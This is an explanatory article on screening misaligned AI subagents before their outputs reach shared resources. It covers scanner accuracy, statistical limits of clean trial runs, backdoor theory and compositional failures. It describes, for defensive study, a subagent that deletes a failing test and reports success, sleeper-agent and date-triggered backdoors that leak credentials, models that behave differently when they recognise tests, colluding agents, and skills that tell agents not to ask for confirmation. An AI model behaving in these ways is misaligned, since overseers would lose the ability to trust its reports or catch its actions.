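# Screening misaligned AI components and subagents before their outputs reach shared resources

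## What is screened, and where a screen can stand

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents divide a task among themselves. Each agent is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, and it takes many steps without a person approving each one. Companies have practical reasons to run several agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new hire and has to coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up the payroll.

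In a system where one agent's output is the next agent's input, errors can spread before anyone notices them. If one agent works toward something its operator never authorised, the others may build on its output long before a person looks at it. Screening means finding that agent or its output early enough to hold it back. Testing each agent on its own before the system starts helps, but Reid and colleagues stress that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because some failures arise only when agents interact. Much of the subject is therefore about where else to check and how much each kind of check catches.

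### A coordinator and five subagents

Suppose a company uses AI agents to maintain its billing software. A coordinator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, reads each request, assigns the subtasks and combines the results. A subagent is any agent that takes a subtask from another agent and returns its result to that agent. This system has five: one searches the documentation and the web, one plans the change, one writes the code, one writes tests and one reviews. All five write to one code repository and to one shared memory, a file of notes kept between tasks.

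A shared resource is anything that several components read, write or use up. Here the shared resources include the repository, the memory, the passwords to the company's servers, the computing budget, and a vote among the subagents on whether a release is ready. A component is any part that the company could replace separately: a subagent, the coordinator, a tool, the language model beneath an agent, or an adapter (a small add-on set of weights that changes how a model behaves). One subagent can therefore contain several components, and only one of them may be misaligned.

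Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup in *Mind Viruses*. They ran six coding agents for 30 turns each in one isolated computing environment, where the agents shared files, kept notes in memory and sent each other private messages. The agents had no coordinator and picked subtasks from a queue, but they could reach one another in much the same ways.

### Misaligned, faulty or taken over

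Suppose the testing subagent deletes a test that keeps failing and reports that everything passes. It may be misaligned. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned agent as one that pursues a goal its operator or user did not request and would not endorse, and here that goal might be a clean report rather than working software. Or the subagent may be merely faulty, if it was pursuing the company's goal but misread the error message and concluded that the test was obsolete. Or an outsider may have taken it over by hiding an instruction to delete the test in a web page that the searching subagent retrieved.

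Misalignment overlaps with takeover, since an agent that obeys a planted instruction also pursues an unauthorised goal while that instruction remains in its context. The two differ in their cause, and so in what the company should repair. Das and colleagues distinguish them by who wrote the harmful content. In the usual attack on an agent's memory, an external adversary plants it, while in the case they study the agent produces it with no adversary involved.

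Plain faults are probably the most common of the three. Reid and colleagues judged in July 2025 that most of the risk to organisations came from models that were not capable enough rather than models that deceive, though they warned that this could change as capabilities grow. The subagent whose output looks wrong is often not the one where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their origin and found a median of 5 recorded hops between the original error and the visible symptom. Typically an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and somebody then acted on it.

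A screen that sees only outputs will have trouble telling ordinary failures from attacks, because the symptoms are nearly the same. Of those 95 ordinary failures, 72 ended in a wrong output and 23 in no answer at all. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, includes a "Byzantine" agent that returns falsified results, arbitrary results or none. The term comes from distributed computing, where it means a participant that may behave in any way. An outsider can also make an attack look like an honest mistake. In an example from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), an agent has to answer whether hertz measure pitch, and it receives planted passages about loudness, amplitude and the range of human hearing. The passages read like a textbook but tilt the agent toward the wrong answer, "no", so from outside it appears simply to have misunderstood its sources.

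Conversely, a component can be harmful without making a visible error. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) studies agents that hide harmful intent behind behaviour that looks cooperative, for instance by steering a discussion from the user's problem to a different subtask. Each of the agent's contributions may be correct but still waste the group's effort.

Some defences try to identify the cause after the fact. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagnosis step that labels each harmful state with its main source: a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. A gate that only decides whether to hold an output can do without this label, at least for the moment, but people testing a screen need it. If the harmless examples in a test include no honest mistakes, the screen will seem better at letting harmless work through than it will be with real, error-prone subagents.

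### Where the unauthorised objective comes from

A component can acquire an unauthorised objective from its instructions, its weights or other agents. Its instructions include anything the agent reads and obeys, such as the system prompt, which is the standing text an operator gives a model before any task arrives. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, so an objective stored in them remains when the prompt changes. Other agents can influence a component even if its prompt and training were sound at the start.

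In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) put one malicious model into a pool with five ordinary ones, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They compared several ways of making it malicious: a hostile prompt, fine-tuning on wrong or unsafe answers, reinforcement learning with reversed rewards, and steering. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing its weights.

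The damage depended a good deal on how the model was made malicious. In one design, a language model chose which member of the pool should answer each question. Averaged over the ten test sets, the published scores come to 0.607 without a malicious member and 0.608 with the prompted one, so the prompt did no damage on average. The average fell to 0.554 with the fine-tuned model, 0.522 with the reinforcement learning model and 0.493 with the steered model. In another design, the models gave each other written feedback. There, the prompted model did more damage on school mathematics than the model trained by reinforcement learning with inverted rewards. The prompted model cut the score from 0.667 to 0.383, while the other left it at 0.663. Results for one method of making a model malicious may not hold for another.

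Agents can influence one another, but the effect varies by model. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one agent started with a prompt that gave it an ideology and the drive to spread it, and it could only send messages. An ideology of AI supremacy took hold among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt it. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

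Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, looked for subtler drift by having three models play games that reward betrayal and giving a neutrally prompted player the same personality questionnaire before and after. In DeepSeek-V3.2, agreement with Machiavellian statements rose by 14 percentage points when all three players had neutral prompts, and by 25 points when one opponent had a malicious prompt and the other a benevolent one. Agreement hardly changed in gpt-oss-120b and fell in Qwen2.5-72B. A change in questionnaire answers does not show that a model would sabotage a code repository.

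The source of misalignment is harder to find when agents can convert one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes populations whose members pass standard safety tests individually but hold misaligned positions as a group, sometimes after the original manipulation has stopped. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that an attacker controls from "infected" agents that those agents have persuaded, and criticise earlier definitions for often grouping the two together. When their defence dealt only with the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

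Most of these experiments introduce the problem through instructions. Following earlier work on misaligned agents, Das and colleagues use a system prompt to simulate the goals they study, because current safety-trained models do not generally pursue them. The ideologies in *Mind Viruses* and the personas in the games also began as system prompts. Security research adds text inserted by an outsider, and Yan and colleagues name prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads), poisoned memory and attacks through tools as the representative families. A high detection rate in such a test shows that a screen can catch a model following bad instructions, but the test usually does not measure whether the screen would catch a model whose training went wrong.

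### Places for a screen

A screen is any procedure that scores a component or its output for misalignment. A monitor is a screen that works while the system runs. The gate is where the system lets an output through, holds it or refuses it. Quarantining an output or a component means holding it apart until somebody has checked it.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic map of the places where a screen can stand. Its title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", the computer security term for a survey that organises a field. (This is a different group from the one behind *Among Us*.) The survey covers 197 works, of which 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations and 82 were newer. It describes six interfaces where information, decisions or authority pass from one participant to another. A harmful output would cross five of them on its way through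 the billing system.

A screen at admission checks whatever enters the system, such as a new subagent, an outside message, or a web page. It can run slowly, but it runs before the work begins, so it can miss an input that is safe on entry and becomes harmful once later steps let it affect more of the system.

The next place a screen can stand is message transfer, for example when the planning subagent tells the coding subagent what to change. A gate here can stop a single message before any agent acts on it. The set of open channels also matters. The system's communication graph shows agents as points and channels as arrows.

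A screen can also stand at the write to shared state, which Yang and colleagues call state propagation. A false note in shared memory keeps influencing subagents long after the exchange that produced it, and blocking its author later does not remove the copies others have already made. Tracing those copies requires recording provenance from this point on, meaning which component produced each item and from which inputs.

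The privileged action is the moment when a subagent uses a password, spends budget or deploys code. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with an attack in which trusted agents pass outside content along to an agent that is allowed to run code or send email. Each handover looks valid by itself, so one can see the violation only by tracing the request back through the whole chain to its origin.

The group decision comes last on the path. If the five subagents vote to release a change, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when all five run on the same model or have read the same poisoned note. They may also be colluding, meaning they coordinate toward a hidden goal that the operator did not approve.

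The sixth interface, detection and intervention, is the screening itself, which includes the monitoring, blocking, isolation and rollback that act on the other five. It can itself be attacked, and an attacker who controls the logs or the monitor controls what the operator learns. Placing a screen later gives it more evidence to judge by but fewer chances to prevent harm. A monitor that covers the whole system often works from less detailed records than one that watches a single agent closely.

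Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their collection whose main contribution is a security evaluation. Only 16 of these tested a defence as well as an attack or failure. By a count of the entries in their table, 34 include an adversary that controls a member of the system. A misaligned subagent would hold the same position, though an adversary there need not have altered the weights. Membership stayed fixed throughout the run in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two allowed limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. Nearly all of the evidence therefore excludes coordinators that start new subagents partway through a job, as real ones may. For 21 works, it would have made sense to run the same attack on a single agent to learn whether the interaction made things worse, but only six did this.

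### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall is the share of misaligned cases that a screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the gate holds an output. Here are invented counts for a screen that sorts the subagents' outputs into three bands:

| Score | Misaligned outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
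| High | 20 | 10 |
| Middle | 75 | 50 |
| Low | 5 | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

A gate that holds only the high band has a recall of 20% (20 of 100) and a false-positive rate of 1% (10 of 1,000). If it holds the middle band too, recall rises to 95% and the false-positive rate to 6%.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the screen scores a random misaligned case above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the table, a misaligned output in the high band outranks 990 harmless ones and ties with 10, so it wins 99.5% of its comparisons. One in the middle band wins 96.5%, and one in the low band, which can only tie, 47%. Weighting these by the number of misaligned outputs in each band gives

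0.20 × 0.995 + 0.75 × 0.965 + 0.05 × 0.47 ≈ 0.95.

A screen with an AUROC of 0.95 can therefore miss four misaligned outputs in five. Most of that 0.95 comes from easy comparisons with the 940 harmless outputs at the bottom, which no gate would have held anyway. For an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless work, only the top row matters, and another screen with the same AUROC might do far better there, or worse. Recall at a stated false-positive rate is the figure to ask for. The share of held outputs that are misaligned also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are misaligned. In a working system, the base rate is presumably well below the one in eleven of this example.

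Many security studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. This rate describes the whole system, since an attack can fail because a screen caught it or because the other agents happened to ignore it. Yang and colleagues also found that 13 of the 44 evaluations computed their own version of the rate, with different units and definitions of success, so 60% in one benchmark and 60% in another may count quite different events.

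## Testing a component before it is admitted, and what tests cannot certify

Suppose the company wants its coding subagent to handle a new invoice format, and an engineer finds a skill for it on a public marketplace. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with its own permissions, so installing a skill comes close to letting a stranger edit the subagent's prompt and code. Connecting a new tool or swapping in a downloaded model carries a similar risk. In each case, the company can test the new component before giving it access to the repository.

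### From origin check to decision

The easiest check, usually done first, is of a skill's origin. The company finds out who published the skill, whether its copy matches the published one, and who controls the address that updates will come from. That control can change hands. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covers 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. It identifies seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could take over while marketplace listings still pointed to them. Those repositories held 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. The company should therefore record a fingerprint of the exact files it tested, and test again if they change.

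The company next runs a static scan, in which software reads the component's files without running them and looks for known malware, risky commands or hidden instructions. It then runs the component in an isolated environment on a set of ordinary tasks, recording its answers and actions, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. Testers then red-team the component by searching for the inputs most likely to cause misbehaviour. A failure found this way shows what can go wrong, but not how often it will in ordinary use.

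After testing, somebody has to admit the component, refuse it, or admit it with fewer permissions than requested. How far the tests can support that decision depends on how good they are. Researchers have now published a fair number of measurements of test quality, at least for scans.

### Scans of agent skills

The broadest comparison comes from Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*. They ran nine skill scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills. A language model wrote another 3,214, and the researchers kept only those whose harmful behaviour actually occurred when an agent loaded them in an isolated environment. The remaining 27 came from the scanners' own test suites. Six of the configurations show the range (the false-positive rates follow from the published counts of false alarms):

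| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | rules only | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

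Scanners that use a language model catch most malicious skills but also flag many harmless ones, because harmless skills also install helper programs, run commands and ask for passwords. Whether such a step is an attack depends on whether the skill's advertised task calls for it. Rule-based scanners often miss malicious skills because they search for telltale code and find none. VirusTotal's tiny false-positive rate probably understates how often it flags harmless skills, because Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from ClawHub, a marketplace that had already screened them. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, ClawHub uses VirusTotal for that screening.

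For misaligned components, attacks written in plain language matter more than malicious code, because an unauthorised objective can consist entirely of instructions. Most scanners do worse on these attacks. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99.2% on malicious code to 74.8% on malicious instructions, and Cisco's rule-based scanner fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that the strongest scanner also collapses on such attacks, but their detailed results put Sentry's full version at 97.6%.

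A scanner's measured quality also depends heavily on where the malicious examples come from. On the 703 skills from real attackers, VirusTotal's recall was 87.9% instead of 21.6%. Of those skills, 609 delivered conventional malware, and two accounts published 569 of them. VirusTotal detected nearly all of the malware but only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials. A company that judged scanners by recent attacks alone would have ranked VirusTotal near the top.

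False alarms are also a problem in real marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the three marketplaces' own reports marked 46.8%, 23% and 6% of their skills as suspicious. For 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs, they compared the skill with the surrounding project, its documentation and its history. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the alarms were false, but it does not prove that the other skills are harmless, because a patient attacker can build a plausible project around a malicious skill.

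Some skills weaken human oversight without containing any attack. A skill's author may tell the agent to proceed without asking for confirmation, perhaps just to save time. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) reports a test of scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA on 400 labelled passages, 61 of which loosened oversight in this way. The scanners caught between 2% and 28% of the 61 without a language model, and between 15% and 46% with one. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed below 0.4, and a quarter of the flags fell on passages that tightened oversight. When the researchers asked the same language model directly about loosened oversight, instead of whether the skill was malicious, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.65, against 0.36 for the best scanner. The exact figures are uncertain with only 61 positive cases, but the gap suggests that much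 of the scanners' weakness came from asking about malice instead of oversight.

Running a skill can settle some cases that reading it cannot. *SkillSentry* (2026) introduces a tool that runs skills in decoy environments. Its developers report that on one benchmark it reached 96.12% recall with a false-positive rate of 4.15%, compared with 42.85% to 53.68% for scanners based on language models or agents. A skill that misbehaves only under a condition the decoy lacks will still pass.

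### Tool servers and downloaded models

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs called servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and the scanner mcp-scan caught four of them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) manually inspected 41 of the 377 servers its rules had flagged as vulnerable and confirmed 37. This 90% precision is high, but inspecting only flagged servers cannot show how many vulnerable ones the rules missed.

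Running a component can reveal vulnerabilities that a static scan misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a laboratory set of nine vulnerable servers, of which a static scan found two and an isolated trial run found all nine. The seven that the scan missed were all written in JavaScript, which the scanner could not yet parse, so better software might close much of this gap. But some properties exist only in a running server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from source code whether a live server enforces its access rules.

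Downloaded models can contain ordinary malware, because many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as the file loads. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads the file and monitors its behaviour. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but caught only 47 of 84 malicious ones. Of the 37 it missed, 23 showed no malicious behaviour while they ran. PickleScan, which reads the file and looks for dangerous imports, missed only five malicious files but flagged 16 harmless ones. Companies that can run both tools would benefit from doing so, because a payload may stay inactive during the trial run but still be visible in the file.

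A site can also label a file safe when no scanner has examined it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face displayed "Safe" for malicious test files uploaded in the Skops format, although none of its scanners supported that format. Even a competent scan of a model file looks only for malicious code and does not examine the weights. If training has given the model an unauthorised objective, the company has to look for it in the model's behaviour or activations.

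### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the company runs the new component on 3,000 tasks and sees no failure. Let p be the true probability that the component fails on one task. If the trials are independent and p stays the same throughout, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be just 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

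p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes its use in emergency medicine to bound the risk of complications that have not occurred yet. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying bound to work published in 1934 and 1983. For a bound of 0.1%, the rule gives 3,000 clean trials, close to the exact number of 2,995 given in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

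With 3,000 clean trials, the company can rule out failure rates above about 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate p. At 0.1%, a component that performs 100,000 tasks would fail about 100 times. The true number may be zero, but the company cannot distinguish between zero and 100 from this test. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100,000 uses, it would need 300,000 clean trials.

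The 5% also adds up across components. If a marketplace tests 100 skills that each fail once in 1,000 tasks, about five of them will pass all 3,000 trials. A skill that fails once in 10,000 tasks passes the same test 74% of the time.

Testing for several kinds of failure requires still more trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets out a rule that a system may work without human review only if the upper bound on the rate of every critical kind of error is below its limit. To keep 95% confidence in five bounds together, an evaluator can allow each a 1% chance of being wrong, which raises the bound after n trials without a failure from 3/n to 4.6/n. Only trials in which the error could have occurred count toward n, so a task that involves no password adds no evidence about password misuse.

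This arithmetic assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the component will later perform. If 1% of real tasks are year-end corrections, the tests included none, and the component fails on every one, it will fail 1,000 times in 100,000 uses, ten times the bound. Testers who make 3,000 trials by rewording 30 tasks also get less evidence than 3,000 independent tasks would provide. If the component behaves the same on every wording of a task, the evidence is closer to 30 trials and the bound closer to 10%. Trials run before an update to the component, or to the model beneath it, no longer count toward the bound.

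Testers who have already found some failures can use a more flexible method to decide when to stop looking for new ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives a running upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure not seen before. Testers can stop once the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The basic version still draws every input independently from one fixed distribution, so it guarantees nothing if the distribution changes between testing and use.

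### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A component can be designed to break that assumption by behaving well until a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to be helpful under evaluation but harmful when the context, such as the year in the system prompt, suggested real use. Earlier backdoors had mostly relied on rare strings of characters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that a cue like the year looks ordinary, so nothing about it would alert a tester or trigger an input filter.

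A newer variant affects agents with tools. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent to make one extra tool call that sends out credentials whenever the system date falls in 2026. The user sees the same reply either way. A test battery would pass this agent at any sample size if it graded only replies, or if it recorded every action but always ran with a 2025 date.

Some triggered behaviour can still be detected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the work that followed *Sleeper Agents*. The most direct advance for admission testing is a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger without knowing the trigger or the behaviour beforehand. When the hidden behaviour was a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the exact form of the bound above, zero false alarms in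 13 is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 21%. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, or triggers in models that an attacker has trained to ignore near matches. Probes trained on activations can also detect when a model with a hidden trigger defects.

Red-teamers may not need the exact trigger to make progress. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), applied to an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, ranked a cluster of phrases about deployment first. None of the phrases set off the hidden behaviour, but they pointed testers to the right topic. According to the review of later work, ordinary safety fine-tuning cannot be relied on to remove such behaviour, though some specialised training has reduced backdoors even without knowledge of the trigger.

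### Models that recognise tests

Even without a planted trigger, a model may behave differently because it can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed this awareness in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two sets of figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

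Models' written remarks give only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from an evaluation or from real use. Of the records, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they first chose the set of up to five questions, from 20 candidates, that produced the most accurate answers. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest.

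Some of what looked like awareness was a reaction to style. Which model wrote the real-use records explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated records written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect. They also note that they measured what a model can do when asked, which leaves open whether it considers the question unasked and acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, examined separately whether awareness is present inside the model, whether the model expresses it, and whether it changes behaviour. It concludes that no single number captures all three.

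A component that recognises most tests, but not all, can pass a long series of them and still misbehave in real use. For example, a hypothetical component might misbehave in 1% of the tasks it believes are real, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 99% of tests, it fails only 0.01% of them and has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing. If it then takes all its later work to be real, it fails about 1,000 times in 100,000 uses. Recognition can also make test results look worse than real use would, if a model misbehaves in a simulation because it expects no consequences. Testers can use *EvalDetectBench* to measure how recognisable each test is, and give more weight to the tests that models mistake for real use.

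### The formal limits

Better tests would help with all of these problems, but some results in theoretical computer science describe limits on what any test could do. These results are easy to overstate because each depends on its assumptions.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that the recipient has no practical way of detecting. Whatever model the trainer starts from, no efficient procedure limited to querying the backdoored model can find an input on which it differs from the clean one. For certain training methods, no efficient procedure can detect the backdoor even with access to the weights and training data. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. They do not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, or that any particular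 language model contains one.

The recipient in that result has to judge the model as a whole, as an admission test does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the easier task of judging a model on one particular input, as a monitor does. They defined it as a game:

1. The attacker picks a clean yes-or-no function f from an agreed class of functions, and a probability distribution over inputs.
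2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with a random input or f* with x*, together with a full description of the function, and has to tell which.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f with an odd exception at the trigger and then remove that exception. The clean and altered cases would then look alike, and the defender could do no better than guess.

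With unlimited computing time, the defender's prospects depend on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is a measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. If the altered share ε is tiny compared with 1/VC, the defender almost always wins, and if it is not, the defender may do little better than toss a coin. The winning strategy starts by sampling the suspect function's answers on random inputs, few enough that the sample probably misses the altered ones. The defender uses the sample to predict what a normal function from the class would answer on the suspect input, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the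 suspect function's actual answer, the defender rejects it.

Finding those predictions can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defence exists. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, roughly all programs of manageable length, assuming that one-way functions exist and that efficient obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation here means scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. They think training is unlikely to produce their construction by accident, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense.

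The authors use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it sees signs of training. They note that in deceptive alignment no attacker has to make the behaviour work for a randomly drawn trigger, so a defence that relies on the random draw may not carry over. They add that a developer, unlike the defender in the game, can inspect the whole training process, which might be enough to find the trigger.

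The broadest claim of impossibility starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. It states that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, starts with any program and any input for it. It constructs a new program that first runs the old one on that input and, if the run finishes, behaves like a known misaligned program. If the run never finishes, the new program never does anything. A perfect test for misalignment could therefore be used to decide whether the old program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this in general. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues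 (2024) conclude from the theorem that nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

The theorem rules out only a test that is always right about every program. A gate needs to be right only about the components submitted to it, and it may refuse any it cannot settle. A language model with fixed limits on input and output always stops, so a tester could in principle check every input, though there are far too many to check in practice. Exhaustive checking is not possible even in principle for an agent that can take unlimited steps with external memory. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) also disputes how far the theorem reaches, finding that it cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits, such as being moral or contained, are decidable. The impossibility therefore does not follow automatically.

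### Ways around the limits

One way to avoid these results is to admit only components from a class that testers can check. Christiano and colleagues give decision trees as an example. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the questions the tree asked and reject the input if there were too many. The check takes about as much computation as running the tree once. Nobody has a comparable check for large neural networks, but a company could still use a simple, checkable program where it does not need a language model, for example as the coordinator.

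The result also changes if the attacker can plant a trigger only by labelling training examples, the case considered in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). The model then has to learn the trigger condition from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker has no lasting advantage. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and the defender's success at reconstructing the condition rose together when the condition was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not. The argument does not cover attackers who change the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggering inputs. These might come from red-teaming or an earlier incident, but a company admitting a new component usually lacks them.

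In response to their own impossibility argument, Melo and colleagues propose building systems whose architecture guarantees the desired property, rather than testing arbitrary models afterwards. The architecture would also guarantee that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. Stopping is a much weaker property than being aligned, but guaranteeing it removes the particular obstacle that the proof from Rice's theorem relies on.

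It is also possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, even if it is undetectable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has detected. Their defender only queries the suspect model, then uses its answers to compute a new one that is accurate on average. The proofs need assumptions about the true relationship between inputs and correct answers. According to Christiano and colleagues, the efficient versions cover relationships that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and a related method that produces an entire clean model covers another restricted class. Tasks such as writing billing software fall outside these classes.

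### Parts that pass alone and fail together

When every component has passed its tests, the results can be combined into a bound for the whole system, provided the system fails exactly when at least one component fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound from 2020 that does not require the components to fail independently. If each component has at least 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is again about 0.1%.

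AI components can also fail in combination even when none of them fails individually. One subagent may be able to read customer records but not send anything out, while another can send email but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but a request that passes through both can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden outcome, may reach it together when the outcome needs capabilities from both. Neither component has to be hostile by design. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls some of the text an agent reads can exploit such a combination without changing either component, and that most skill scanners examine one skill at a time.

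A list of approved agents can still permit an unsafe combination. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short argument for this, retold here with four agents. Suppose A is safe with D, and C is safe with B, but A and B are unsafe together. Any list that includes every agent from a safe pair includes both A and B, and so permits the unsafe pair.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows that each skill in a safe combination is also safe alone, assuming that combining skills only adds possible actions. But in practice one component may restrain another, as a gate does, so a system can be safer than its parts.

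Testing pairs is not enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes tests on groups of three updates to the components around an agent's model. The researchers tried all eight configurations of each group: no update, each update alone, each pair, and all three. They found cases where the three updates together caused a failure even though the other seven configurations were safe and still did their job. A company with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and running 3,000 trials for each group of three would take about 3.4 million runs. A monitor that could read every agent's context would have a simpler task, since it could treat the whole group as one agent. But *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms.

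## Reading a component's activations and weights

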